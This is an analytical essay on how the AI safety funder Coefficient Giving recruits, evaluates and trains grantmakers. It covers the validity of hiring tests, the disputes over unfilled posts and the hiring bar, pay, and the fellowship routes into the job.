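Funders can do better by combining methods. Sackett and colleagues calculated the average validity of every possible combination of up to five common methods, including structured interviews and ability tests, and got 0.47, only slightly below the 0.51 they got with the older estimates. CG's full process, which uses several tests followed by interviews and references, could plausibly do about as well.

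No one has shown that hiring tests predict who will make good grants. The published figures on how well such tests predict performance come from many kinds of work and rely largely on supervisors' ratings. It is much harder for a supervisor to tell whether a grantmaker has funded the right organization than whether a mechanic has fixed a machine, so even a test that predicts supervisors' ratings well might not predict good grants.

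CG would also struggle to measure how well its own tests predict performance. If it hired ten people and compared their scores with their later performance, the standard error of the correlation would be almost 0.4, too large to distinguish a useful test from a useless one. It would need about 47 hires to have a good chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4, and more if they had all scored highly. Smaller employers have even less data. *Takeaways from EAF's Hiring Round* compares candidates' results on an ability test with their results in other parts of the process. The correlation was 0.19 for one job, based on six people, and 0.79 for another, based on four.

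### The 10th and the 30th of 1,500 applicants

A simple calculation shows how much a funder can learn about its best applicants from a test of ordinary validity. Suppose that 1,500 people apply, as in CG's 2026 round, that their scores and their true quality as grantmakers are both normally distributed, and that the test has a validity of 0.4. A candidate's expected quality is then 0.4 times their score, with both measured in standard deviations from the applicant average.

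The 10th-ranked applicant is at the edge of the top 0.67%, which corresponds to a score about 2.47 standard deviations above average. Multiplying by 0.4 gives an expected quality of 0.99. The 30th is at the edge of the top 2%, with a score of about 2.05 and an expected quality of 0.82. The gap between them is only 0.17 standard deviations. The same calculation with a weaker and a stronger test gives these results:

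| Validity | Expected quality of the 10th | Expected quality of the 30th | Chance that the 30th is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 48% |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 45% |
| 0.6 | 1.48 | 1.23 | 41% |

The ranking is so uncertain because candidates with the same score still differ widely. With a validity of 0.4, the standard deviation of quality among people with identical scores is √(1 − 0.4²), or about 0.92, times the standard deviation among all applicants. The 10th-ranked person has about a one-in-seven chance of being worse than the average applicant.

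The test is quite useful for narrowing 1,500 people to 30, but almost useless for ranking those 30. A funder would learn more by giving all 30 a longer task or a short trial than by arguing over small differences in their scores.

The small gap can still matter when grantmakers direct large sums. Suppose, for illustration, that one standard deviation of quality changes the value of a grantmaker's portfolio by 20%. For someone who directs $20 million a year, a gap of 0.17 standard deviations would then be worth almost $700,000 a year. That may justify another day of testing, but it is far less than the value of a year of a competent grantmaker's work.

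The calculation is relevant to the dispute over whether CG should lower its hiring bar, but can't settle it, because it compares applicants with one another, not with the demands of the job. If the average applicant would be a very poor grantmaker, someone one standard deviation better could still be a poor one. Muehlhauser himself qualifies CG's judgments about who meets the bar, saying they reflect what CG can assess "with limited investment by both us and the candidate".

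Several of the assumptions are also doubtful. The quality of grantmakers may not follow a bell curve. If a few are many times better than the rest, as some believe is true of researchers, then missing one of them would be a much bigger loss than the example suggests. But a funder would benefit from such large differences only if its test could identify the best people.

A test may also be less valid among the top candidates than across the whole pool. Much of its overall validity may come from separating people who know the field from people who don't, which is easy. The top 30 all know the field, so among them its validity could be well below 0.4, and their order would then mean even less.

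Finally, CG was hiring for more than ten positions in the 2026 round, so it wasn't choosing from a single list. The best candidate for the China role might be a poor choice for biosecurity. CG also collects new evidence at each stage, so its final ranking should be more accurate than one based on any single test.

### Whether reviewers can recognize good proposals

Designing a good test requires a reliable measure of success in the job. The largest body of evidence on judging proposals comes from science, where funders ask researchers to score applications and can later count publications and citations.

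Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, studied more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They found that a reviewer score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations to the resulting research, even after allowing for the applicant's record.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed these data using only the 102,740 funded grants that reviewers had placed in the top 20%, because the NIH often has to choose among applications of that quality. Among these grants, the scores predicted productivity poorly. The two results are compatible and resemble the ranking example, since reviewers can tell strong applications from weak ones but have trouble ordering the strong ones.

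The NIH data also have a restricted range, because nobody can count the papers from a project that never got funded. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) argues that this makes funded grants a poor test of reviewers' skill. The few grants funded despite weaker scores are not typical of proposals with those scores, since officials had some reason to pick them. The NIH also negotiates with applicants to fix problems that reviewers found, so the funded project differs from the one they scored. Lindner and Nakamura both worked at the NIH center that runs peer review, which gave them an interest in defending it, but their argument is sound. It applies even more strongly to AI safety grantmakers, who often reshape a proposal before they recommend it.

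Another way to test judgment is to see whether reviewers agree. If two experts score the same proposal very differently, at least one of them must be a poor guide to its overall quality. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Elizabeth Pier and colleagues, 2018) found essentially no agreement among 43 reviewers who assessed 25 applications in a replica of the NIH process. But all the applications had eventually won funding, so the reviewers were again trying to tell good proposals apart.

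Reviewers seem to agree more easily about what to reject than about what to fund. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* set a hypothetical funding threshold and checked whether pairs of reviewers put each application on the same side of it. The pairs agreed on 81–82% of the poorer applications but on only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of the difference arises because the threshold left a much wider range of scores for unfundable applications. Pairs with more expertise did not agree more often.

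*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) looked for causes of disagreement in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It examined factors including reviewers' expertise, experience and similarity to one another. Several factors were statistically significantly associated with agreement, but most of the effects were small. A funder therefore can't count on resolving disagreement by choosing more experienced reviewers.

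Some funders report much better results. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that the experts who assessed applications to a European Union program, usually in groups of three, agreed closely even before they met to discuss their scores. Overall, though, the evidence is discouraging. A *Registered report protocol* on reviewer agreement quotes a literature survey that called peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance".

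AI safety grantmakers have some advantages over these reviewers. They can call a former colleague of the applicant, ask follow-up questions and watch what a grantee does with a small first grant. They also have to answer harder questions, such as whether a new organization should exist at all. CG could find out how far its own grantmakers agree by having two of them assess the same proposals separately before they talk. This would take staff time but would not require waiting years for results. It would not show whether their judgments are correct, since two grantmakers can agree and both be wrong.

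### Scoring forecasts and looking back at grants

Forecasts are a more direct record of individual judgment. When CG's staff investigate a grant, they often write down the probability of particular outcomes, such as the grantee reaching a milestone by a certain date. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022), CG, then called Open Philanthropy, scored more than 700 of these forecasts.

Staff were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. Their average Brier score was about 0.22. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so staff did only modestly better than always answering 50%.

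It is hard to know how good that is because staff chose their own questions, and a person who forecasts uncertain events will get a worse score than one who forecasts easy ones. For the same reason, a funder can't fairly rank its grantmakers by their scores unless they answer the same questions.

Forecasts also measure only part of the job. A grantmaker may correctly predict that a new think tank will hire five people and publish four reports, and still be wrong to think the reports will matter. Active grantmakers also use much of their skill before there is anything to forecast.

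A funder can also review what its past grants achieved. In *2018–2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees: How Did They Do?* (2021), Nuño Sempere used public information to assess about two dozen of that fund's grants. He concluded that around half had gone at least as well as expected, and he found too little information to judge roughly a quarter.

His review shows that a single outsider can do useful work of this kind, but it can't establish how skilled the fund's managers were. Managers who take risks on unknown people should expect many failures, which a few great successes could outweigh. Someone who funded only safe projects might succeed more often but do less good. The review also covered only a few grants, which several people had chosen together.

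### Why grantmakers get so little feedback

The outcomes that matter most take years to appear. When CG first funded the program that became MATS, there was little evidence of how large it would grow. Hazell left CG after two and a half years, probably too soon to see the results of many of his own grants. By the time a funder can judge someone's early decisions, that person may have left, and the funder may have used the same tests to hire several more people.

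Rejected projects leave even less evidence. When a funder turns down an applicant who then gives up, nobody finds out whether the project would have succeeded. The same is true of rejected candidates for grantmaking jobs. After the 2018 round, Muehlhauser suspected that several people the funder hadn't hired could excel there in the future, but the funder had no direct way to check.

Funders could learn from projects that one rejected and another supported. Muehlhauser says he knows discouraging information about some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees and wonders whether grantmakers with more time would have made the same choices. If both funders recorded their reasons and reviewed these cases a few years later, they could see who had been right more often. The comparison would be imperfect, since the second funder's money may have changed the project, but it would include some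 of the rejections that a funder's own records leave out.

Some of the remaining evidence is confidential. Muehlhauser says CG has learned from more than a decade of watching its grants, partly through private information about what grantees achieved. Its staff may therefore have a much better idea than outsiders of which grantmakers have good judgment, but outsiders can't check their assessments. A grantmaker moving to another funder may also be unable to describe their best work.

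Even a well-known grant can be hard to evaluate. A commenter under Muehlhauser's appeal wrote that CG's grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight and asked for public reflection on what went wrong. To judge the decision fairly, a reviewer would need to know what the grantmakers could have known at the time, what influence the money bought, and how OpenAI would have developed without it.

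## Why hiring rounds end with jobs unfilled

Luke Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that Coefficient Giving (CG) "routinely" closes hiring rounds with fewer new staff than it planned for. His colleagues have said similar things for years but have explained the shortfall differently, and some of their explanations concern CG's own choices more than a lack of good applicants.

### What CG has disclosed about five rounds

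In October 2023, staff at CG, then called Open Philanthropy, used Open Philanthropy's *AMA* ("ask me anything", 2023) to answer questions about a hiring round for more than 20 jobs in AI safety, biosecurity and related areas. Some of the jobs were for executive assistants and operations staff. Partway through the round, the technical AI safety team had 53 applicants and the AI governance team had about twice as many.

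The table compares that round with four others. "Not stated" means the source in the last column gives no figure, though CG may have released one elsewhere.

| Round | Jobs offered | Applicants | Hires | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, research analysts | Not stated | Total not stated; more than 100 had very strong résumés | 5 | Muehlhauser |
| 2023, catastrophic risks | More than 20 | Total not stated; about 150 for the two AI teams partway through | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
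| 2024, technical AI safety | Not stated | Total not stated; one candidate left at the end | At least 1 | Mendel |
| Late 2025, technical AI safety | 3 or 4 | Not stated | Not stated | Mendel |
| Spring 2026, catastrophic risks | 10 or more | More than 1,500 | Not stated | Coefficient Giving for the jobs, a rejection email for the applicants |

No row gives both the number of jobs and the number of people hired, so outsiders can't calculate how far any of these rounds fell short and have to rely on what staff say. Eli Rose of the capacity-building team said in 2023 that he had seen rounds end with no hires. In others, he thought, his team wouldn't have hired anyone if the top one to three candidates hadn't been available. A colleague who had run about four rounds agreed. When CG offered Jake Mendel his job in 2024, he learned that he was the only candidate still under consideration and that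 CG had no one else to hire if he declined.

Stories like these help CG recruit because they suggest to hesitant candidates that a job they turn down would stay empty. Mendel uses his own case to make that argument. But several people have told such stories over several years, and Rose added that CG might be setting its standards too high, which someone would be unlikely to invent to attract candidates. The accounts all concern one funder, so they can't show whether smaller funders have the same trouble.

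### Growth and departures

CG has not generally had trouble hiring. It nearly doubled its staff in 2022 and had added more than 30 people in 2023 by the time Open Philanthropy (2023) announced the autumn round. Its next annual letter listed about 110 staff, more than twice as many as two years earlier. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reported that the team working with outside donors had grown from 2 people to 10, and that CG planned to hire about 70 more people across the organization in 2026.

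The technical AI safety team tripled in the year to late 2025, but it still had only three grant investigators. CG evidently finds it much easier to recruit for jobs that don't require knowing AI safety well.

It has also lost some of the people who did know the field. Daniel Dewey and Catherine Olsson, who led its early grantmaking on alignment, both left to work on alignment more directly. Holden Karnofsky stepped down as co-chief executive to concentrate on AI, then left Open Philanthropy to become a visiting scholar at Carnegie California. In 2025 CG lost Tom Davidson, Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, three of its longest-serving thinkers on AI strategy. Cotra had been leading the technical grantmaking team in 2023. Hazell left in 2026.

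Alexander Berger, CG's chief executive, saw a benefit in the 2025 departures because they showed that other organizations now had places for such people. He also said that CG increasingly needed researchers who could turn work on AI strategy into plans for grants, and wrote that the gap between a good theoretical paper and a funding plan is large. Each such departure takes away years of knowledge as well as a worker, and a small team can lose most of its experience when one or two people leave.

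### Why 1,500 applications were too few

In the spring 2026 round, CG extended the deadline from 17 to 24 May because of "insufficient applications", according to Muehlhauser. A month after the deadline, an angry applicant posted the rejection email, in which CG said it had received more than 1,500 applications.

Timing may explain part of the contradiction. CG decided to extend the deadline when at least a week remained, and staff had noted in 2023 that many people apply right around the deadline. CG hasn't said how many of the 1,500 arrived after Muehlhauser wrote his appeal.

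The 1,500 applicants were also spread across at least seven types of grantmaking job and at least three senior generalist posts. Ten jobs would mean an average of about 150 applicants each, but hardly any of the 1,500 could have filled the China post, which required fluent Mandarin. CG could easily have had a surplus of applicants for one job and nobody suitable for another.

Most importantly, CG was probably counting only the applicants it might hire. When a commenter asked why rounds end with jobs unfilled, Muehlhauser replied that too few people turn out to be above the hiring bar. CG leaves a job empty rather than hire someone it judges to be below that bar. A funder can have 1,500 applicants and still want more if it expects only a handful to meet its standard.

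CG seems unlikely to have extended the deadline to make its acceptance rate look more impressive, which was one commenter's more cynical explanation. If CG hired ten people from 1,500 applicants, its acceptance rate would be below 1%, which is impressive enough. More applications would also mean more work for the staff reading them, and a huge pool makes CG's claims of a shortage harder to believe, as the reaction to the rejection email showed.

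### Few applicants know the field well

The rejection email showed that CG favors people already involved in the field. Mendel likewise says it helps to know a lot about technical AI safety and the people who work on it. But he says most people with this knowledge are settled in their jobs and unlikely to apply.

But the 2018 round suggests a lack of suitable people was not always the main problem. Muehlhauser considered the pool strong because more than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed to share the funder's aims. He blamed the shortfall on the funder, which couldn't identify the right people quickly or make use of most of the strongest applicants. Its research jobs were poorly defined, and he warned that producing proper training materials could take years.

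That round was for research analysts, and CG has much more experience of grantmaking now. Still, how much context applicants need depends partly on how much CG can teach them. A funder with good training can hire someone clever who knows little about the field, instead of having to wait for people who have learned about it elsewhere. Fellowships that let people try grantmaking could also widen the pool of applicants.

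### Researchers rarely apply

Researchers are even harder to attract. In 2023 the technical team had half as many applicants as the governance team, and Rose expected it to get far fewer than AI companies do when recruiting similar people for safety research. He thought that fewer of the right people had heard of the jobs and that CG couldn't compete on salary.

The staff who answered questions that year also said it had been hard to find technical people who wanted to focus on grants instead of "more thoroughly technical work". Mendel gave the same explanation two years later.

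Unlike the other causes, this is one CG can't fix by running a better hiring process. It can only make grantmaking look more attractive, accept people with weaker technical backgrounds, or find ways to use researchers' judgment without hiring them. The departures of Dewey and Olsson suggest that CG may also struggle to keep the researchers it hires.

### Managers are short of time

CG's managers have to supervise new grantmakers while also making grants, setting strategy and recruiting. Muehlhauser says their lack of time is one reason CG keeps its hiring bar high.

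Coefficient Giving's job ads support him. In the spring 2026 round, it sought a chief of staff for Muehlhauser's team who could manage grantmakers, design hiring rounds and run them from start to finish. When it recruited for up to four more senior generalists, it said leadership capacity had become an "increasingly important constraint".

Robi Rahman, a commenter on Muehlhauser's appeal, suggested that CG hire more managers. CG is trying to, but experienced people who also understand AI safety are the hardest to find, and somebody has to take time to recruit and train them. CG can avoid this problem by promoting its own staff, but it has to hire them several years before it needs them as managers. Emily Oehlsen and Otis Reid, for example, joined in 2021 without management roles, and by 2026 each was responsible for roughly half of CG's grantmaking.

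### CG started hiring late

For several years, CG didn't do this on AI governance. Muehlhauser had led that work since about 2019, but its priorities kept changing, and he worried about hiring people into jobs that might soon disappear. By 2022 there was so much to do that he felt he had to hire anyway. He told applicants in 2023 that the delay had been a mistake and that he should have started expanding the team by 2021.

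Earlier caution about junior hires caused some of today's shortage of managers. Someone who joined the team in 2021 would have had about five years of experience by the spring 2026 round, close to the seniority that Hazell says CG struggles to recruit.

Hazell also thinks CG has probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly, possibly including recently. He adds that these mistakes do more damage than one employer's normally would, because CG accounts for a very large share of AI safety grantmaking.

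CG's caution has also slowed its hiring. Its process often took two to three months in 2023, and candidates sometimes accept other jobs before finishing it. CG has said it generally accepts this risk because it would rather lose a possible fit than hire someone without the right information. That is reasonable when there are plenty of good candidates, but when only one is left at the end of a round, losing that person can leave the job unfilled.

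### Authority over money

Funders also hesitate to let new people direct large sums, which Hazell sees as one reason they hire slowly. If a manager has to closely review every grant a new employee makes, each hire adds less capacity and takes more of the manager's time.

This was probably a bigger obstacle in the past. Mendel says CG trusted him much more than he had expected and let him decide based on his own view of the research. CG has since given grantmakers even more freedom. Oehlsen wrote in CG's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from late summer 2026, that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. In one case, CG approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after first speaking with its founder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman.

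But donors can take authority back. When Berger became sole chief executive of Open Philanthropy in 2023, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz were becoming more involved, and the organization said that some decisions its staff would until recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's input. Even a new grantmaker whose manager trusts them can find that a grant depends on a donor they rarely meet.

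### Pay and competition

Coefficient Giving's pay is high for a charity but low compared with what AI companies offer. The table gives the starting pay it advertised in the late 2025 technical round and in the spring 2026 round, which did not include the technical team. Figures are rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Level | Technical AI safety, late 2025 | Other catastrophic-risk teams, spring 2026 |
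|---|---|---|
| Senior program associate | $126,200–$171,000 | $151,800–$189,000 |
| Associate program officer | $172,400–$233,600 | $204,500–$254,000 |
| Program officer | Not advertised | $225,000–$280,000 |
| Senior program officer | $211,600–$286,700 | $257,000–$319,500 |

For the three levels that appear in both rounds, the bottom of the pay range was about 20% higher in 2026 and the top about 10% higher. This looks like a general raise, since CG had no obvious reason to pay its technical specialists less than everyone else. In the technical ad, CG also promised that exceptional candidates could earn significantly more than the listed range.

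CG has traditionally aimed to pay at the 75th percentile in a survey of other large foundations. It wanted to match what candidates might earn at foundations, universities or leading nonprofits, but not in technology or finance. In 2023 a questioner pointed out that nonprofits paid some technical safety researchers up to about $400,000, and that San Francisco Bay Area transit police could earn $203,000. CG conceded the point about researchers. It had already raised the advertised pay for two technical jobs and was planning a separate pay scale for the team.

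The comparison with foundations makes even less sense now. Berger wrote in March 2026 that some of the people CG tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at big AI companies, and that they consider this work about as valuable as grantmaking. He said CG wouldn't match those offers but was considering changes to make its pay more competitive.

CG could afford to raise pay substantially. Giving 50 grantmakers an extra $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year, about 1% of the $1 billion it expected to give in 2026. A raise of that size would be worthwhile if it led to even one or two more good hires. But it would pressure grantees to raise their own salaries, and it might attract people who care more about the money than the work. CG hasn't published how many candidates turn down its offers or why, so it is hard to tell how many jobs better pay would fill.

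Competition from new foundations is less of a problem for the field. When Hazell moved from CG to Astralis Foundation, AI safety didn't lose a grantmaker. CG also takes people from other employers. The questioner who compared CG to Harvard in 2023 had heard leaders of other effective altruist organizations complain that their best candidates kept going to work at CG.

### The dispute over the hiring bar

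One cause of CG's empty posts is its hiring bar, which it sets itself. Rahman asked why CG didn't simply make an offer to the runner-up. Muehlhauser said it sometimes does, but won't hire anyone below the bar. He said there were several reasons for this and gave one, that managers' time is scarce.

Another commenter didn't think this could justify leaving millions of dollars unspent for a year, and suspected that CG's staff liked belonging to an elite organization. Muehlhauser had advertised CG as "talent-dense". A third commenter, VeryJerry, compared CG to someone who begs for help to save the world but refuses it from anyone who isn't quite brilliant enough.

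Scott Alexander named five organizations that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. If these groups needed money and CG had plenty, he didn't see why CG needed brilliant new staff to give it to them. He also argued that if the temporary grantmakers at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) are doing good work, CG should be able to do the same, and if they aren't, SFF should stop.

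Julia Wise, another commenter, pointed out that CG had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the previous year. Muehlhauser gave four reasons why an organization CG likes might still be short of money:

- The organization may want to rely less on CG, and money from other funders is scarcer.
- It could spend more money usefully, but not well enough to meet CG's funding bar.
- It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and CG can't reassess every grantee every few months.
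- It may be waiting for CG to consider a renewal or a larger grant.

The first two are good answers to Alexander, because hiring more grantmakers wouldn't help in either case, but the last two support him. If a known organization is waiting for someone to check its plans, a capable junior grantmaker could probably do most of the checking, and CG would lose little by hiring someone slightly below its usual standard.

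Muehlhauser's answer about SFF is stronger, because he expected his team's new staff to work mostly on strategy and starting organizations. A weak grantmaker might pick the wrong gap to fill or persuade the wrong founder to leave a good job. So his replies justify a high bar for that work, but not the same bar for people who would mainly handle renewals.

Mendel's defense is vaguer. He said the technical team would probably set a slightly lower bar in late 2025 than before, because it really wanted to fill the jobs. But he thought lowering it a lot would have "diffuse long-term negative effects", which he didn't describe, and he admitted CG might have the balance wrong. Rose had been more critical in 2023. He tentatively guessed that the bar had been somewhat too high, though he thought some of this was reasonable while strategy kept changing and CG needed people who could do many kinds of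 work.

The best argument for a high bar is that if CG hired weaker grantmakers, it might have to restore some of the checks it has removed, which would slow down the strong grantmakers too. Berger says CG wants to follow Netflix, which, as it grew, hired ever more high-performing people to try to avoid adding rules. CG has also reduced the number of people who must approve a grant, so a bad judgment is more likely to go through.

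However, one of CG's favorite success stories began with a hire it had doubts about. In 2015 it hired Lewis Bollard to run its farm animal welfare program when he was only a couple of years out of law school, and it said publicly that he might not have enough experience. Berger now credits Bollard's team with improving the lives of billions of animals. CG naturally talks about the gambles that worked out, so this case can't show how often they do. But it does show that CG's doubts about a candidate can be wrong, which is a reason to take some risks on candidates near the bar.

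### What a bad hire costs compared with an empty post

An unfilled job usually delays grants, but the money remains available. Muehlhauser says it will "sit in an account for another year", so the harm depends on how much less the money can achieve if CG spends it later.

Suppose a grantmaker would direct $20 million a year, and the money loses 20% of its value if CG spends it a year late. Leaving the post empty for a year would then cost the equivalent of $4 million.

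Now suppose CG hires a weaker candidate instead. Pay and overheads come to $400,000. The new hire also takes up a tenth of the time of a manager who directs $30 million a year, which delays $3 million of the manager's own grants and costs another $600,000. The total is $1 million before counting any poor judgments. Hiring the weaker candidate is still better than hiring nobody if those judgments waste less than $3 million of the $20 million, which means the candidate's grants must be more than 85% as good as a strong grantmaker's.

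The threshold changes a lot with the cost of delay, which applies to the manager's grants too:

| Value lost by spending a year late | How good the weaker hire's grants must be |
|---|---|
| 5% | 98% as good as a strong grantmaker's |
| 20% | 85% as good |
| 40% | 68% as good |

CG believes that delay does significant harm, which weakens its case for waiting. Oehlsen argues that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years and that organizations need time to grow, so money they receive now is worth more than money they receive in two years. If she is right, CG should be willing to accept weaker candidates than it would if delay did little harm, which supports the commenters who want a lower bar.

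In the earlier ranking example, the gap between the 10th and the 30th applicant was worth about 3% of a grantmaker's portfolio. If candidates just below CG's bar differ from those just above it by a similar amount, leaving the post empty is a mistake. But the finalists CG rejects may fall much further below the bar, and only CG can see how far.

The example also leaves out some of the worst outcomes. A grant can do harm, such as by funding a campaign that turns politicians against AI safety, and a few harmful grants could outweigh many useful ones. An employer may also find it hard to dismiss a mediocre hire, who could take up a manager's time for years and leave no room for a better candidate who applies six months later.

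CG can limit these risks by offering a fixed-term contract, capping the size of grants a newcomer can recommend, or restricting the job to grant renewals. None of these would suit every role, and a short contract may put off people who would have to leave a secure job. But they would let CG hire some people it is unsure about without giving them full responsibility immediately.

Waiting also makes more sense if the next round is likely to produce someone better, but CG has reported shortages in so many rounds that it shouldn't count on this. If the post stays empty for two or three years, the loss from waiting is much larger than in the example.

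### CG relaxed a different standard

A commenter called Buhl suggested that CG instead keep its hiring bar and investigate each grant less thoroughly, so that its existing staff could make more grants. Hazell replied in June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already less rigorous than they had been a year earlier.

CG has since confirmed that it shortened its investigations, and its spending has risen fast. Oehlsen reports that CG committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 and was on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

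These figures weaken the claim that money goes unspent whenever CG fails to fill a job. Much of the growth came from making grants larger, which takes little extra staff time. Most of CG's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from this year, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, received a three-year, $68 million renewal.

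Yet Oehlsen still calls staff time the main thing keeping CG from having more impact. Both can be true if most of the work left undone is slow, such as finding a founder for an organization that doesn't exist yet. The value of filling a post then depends heavily on how well these projects turn out. Aaron Scher, commenting on Muehlhauser's appeal in July, said he hadn't seen evidence that would justify much confidence in such projects.

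Coefficient Giving is also putting more effort into recruitment. Over the summer, it advertised for several recruiters, including headhunters, and it hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Better searching would find more good candidates without lowering standards, though it will take time.

### The complaint that open invitations waste applicants' time

Many applicants feel misled because CG describes a desperate shortage, tells people who doubt their qualifications to apply anyway, and then rejects nearly all of them. A commenter who had been through several such hiring processes called them humiliating, and said employers should admit that they expect a thousand hours of involvement in AI safety before they will consider anyone.

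The same commenter strongly doubted that CG gets fewer than ten qualified applicants for each job. That doubt is reasonable, given the hundred strong résumés in CG's account of 2018. But a qualified applicant isn't necessarily one CG would hire, and CG rarely explains the difference in its public appeals.

If each of the 1,500 applicants in 2026 spent three hours on the project proposals and the brief assignment, they spent 4,500 hours in total, more than two years of full-time work. One additional good grantmaker could easily be worth that much time to the world, but CG gets the new employee while the applicants it rejects put in most of the hours.

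CG has a reason to encourage people who are unsure of themselves. Muehlhauser thought that 3 of the 5 people hired in the 2018 round, and 7 of the 17 invited to the trial, might not have applied without the funder's encouragement. But most of the best performers had several links to the funder's networks, and none came from messages to strangers. This is good evidence for contacting promising people personally, but it doesn't show that a general invitation to thousands of readers brings in many suitable candidates.

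Open applications have some benefits. CG said in 2023 that only a minority of its hires came through referrals or active networking, and that many of its best hires had no earlier connection to it. If CG relied on personal contacts alone, it would miss people like these and strengthen the impression that it hires its friends.

CG could keep applications open and still waste less of people's time. One researcher interested in a grantmaking job sent messages asking whether CG would consider his specialty, enhancing human intelligence. He wanted a quick yes or no and didn't hear back. CG does have a general expression-of-interest form, but people can't learn from it whether a full application is worth the effort. A short first stage covering only experience and specialty would let CG turn away the least likely candidates before they wrote any proposals. CG could also publish how many people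 reached each stage of its last round and what they had done before, so that future applicants could judge their chances.

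## How grantmakers learn the job

Better training could widen the pool of applicants, but little exists. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few programs that teach grantmaking. It quotes Ollie Rodriguez, formerly of Longview Philanthropy, who calls the work "more like a skill than a path". Most grantmakers learn the job after a funder has hired them.

### Why outsiders can't study the work

Because funders keep most of their reasoning private, outsiders have few examples to learn from. In *A Conversation on the final day of Inkhaven*, the speaker who most wants a training program says outsiders see little beyond occasional RFPs. CG had recently started a blog, but it had barely three posts. He thinks CG keeps its documents private because it fears hostile press coverage, not because they contain valuable secrets, and that it would happily show them to a trainee three weeks into a fellowship.

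Funders probably worry about more than bad press when deciding whether to publish grant write-ups. A write-up may repeat what a former colleague said in confidence about an applicant's temper, and if a funder published such remarks, people would stop speaking frankly to it. Judgments about people are therefore the hardest parts to publish, and they are also what newcomers have the least chance to practice elsewhere.

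Some material is public. Effective Altruism Funds publishes reports on the grants it makes, and 80,000 Hours suggests readers ask how they would have evaluated those grants and what they would want to know before renewing them. It also recommends reading Michael Dickens, a donor who explains his giving in great detail. These exercises can teach someone to ask better questions, and a well-argued write-up may attract a hiring manager's attention. But grant reports include little about the proposals a fund rejected. Because results take years to appear, a reader who disagrees with a grant may also never find out who was right.

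### Apprenticeship inside a funder

The most detailed public description of a new grantmaker's tasks at CG comes from a fellowship listing. MATS offers a stream on CG's technical AI safety team and says its fellows get about as much freedom as a new grantmaker there. They investigate grants and write them up with a mentor, process incoming proposals, and may draft a section of a future RFP, which can require a long literature review and conversations with many outside experts. For active grantmaking, they assess whether a possible project is important, neglected and tractable, then pitch the best ideas to people who could carry them out. Fellows meet one-on-one with their mentor at least once a week, much as an employee would with a manager.

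New grantmakers also have to learn unfamiliar subjects fast. Hazell's work has included crash courses in American tort law, hiring problems in the European Union, and the obstacles AI companies face in monitoring models that customers already use. 80,000 Hours advises grantmakers to use their first round of reading to prepare questions for someone who knows more.

Other lessons come only from having money to give, not from evaluating old grants at home. Applicants may flatter a grantmaker or treat a passing suggestion as a condition of funding, so the grantmaker has to learn to discount praise and word suggestions carefully.

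A senior colleague usually checks a newcomer's recommendation. If the write-up states which facts would change the decision and how strong the evidence is, the colleague can challenge the weak points, and the newcomer learns from that. CG recently moved to a single approver for most grants, which has probably reduced this feedback, since fewer people now have to read a newcomer's reasoning before the money goes out.

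A new grantmaker can gain authority quickly, as Jake Mendel did. According to Open Philanthropy's *Jake Mendel*, he joined in November 2024 as a program associate. By Mendel's own account, the conversations that turned a $10,000 request into a $1 million grant began around then, so he was shaping a large grant almost from the start. He later became a program officer, and Coefficient Giving's *Jake Mendel* now lists him as a senior program officer working on special projects. He had research experience that the team badly needed, so other newcomers may rise more slowly.

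It is unclear how long newcomers usually take to become independent. Muehlhauser doesn't say when the four early-career hires he praised stopped needing close supervision. He expects a new grantmaker to move large sums in the first year, but a manager could still be reviewing every grant.

Some people learn in a related job first. MATS describes a biosecurity researcher who spent more than three years at CG before recently moving into grantmaking. 80,000 Hours suggests working as a grantmaker's research or executive assistant. Assistants may see why a funder rejects proposals long before they have to recommend grants themselves, but this route can be slow.

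### Fellowships that place people with grantmakers

The CG stream in MATS is the closest thing to a training program for the job. Two of its four mentors, Mendel and Max Nadeau, are program officers. The others are an operations associate and the technical team's chief of staff, who previously spent six years at GiveWell. The few people who investigate grants therefore don't have to do all the teaching. Applicants need clear communication, good judgment and some background in technical AI safety, though the background matters slightly less for generalists.

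MATS scheduled its autumn 2026 program for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, and offered fellows $5,000 a month. Its winter program, from January to April 2027, lasts 12 weeks and pays $6,400 a month. Fellows can also apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS's *Autumn 2026* reports that roughly 80% of recent applicants were successful.

Ten weeks is long enough to investigate a grant or two, and slightly longer than the two months staff needed in the 2018 trial to see who suited the job. But a fellow would need the extension to see much of what a grantee did with the money. The CG stream's listing omits its cohort, its number of places and whether CG has hired anyone from it. The listing describes what fellows "would" do, so the stream may have had no fellows when MATS wrote it.

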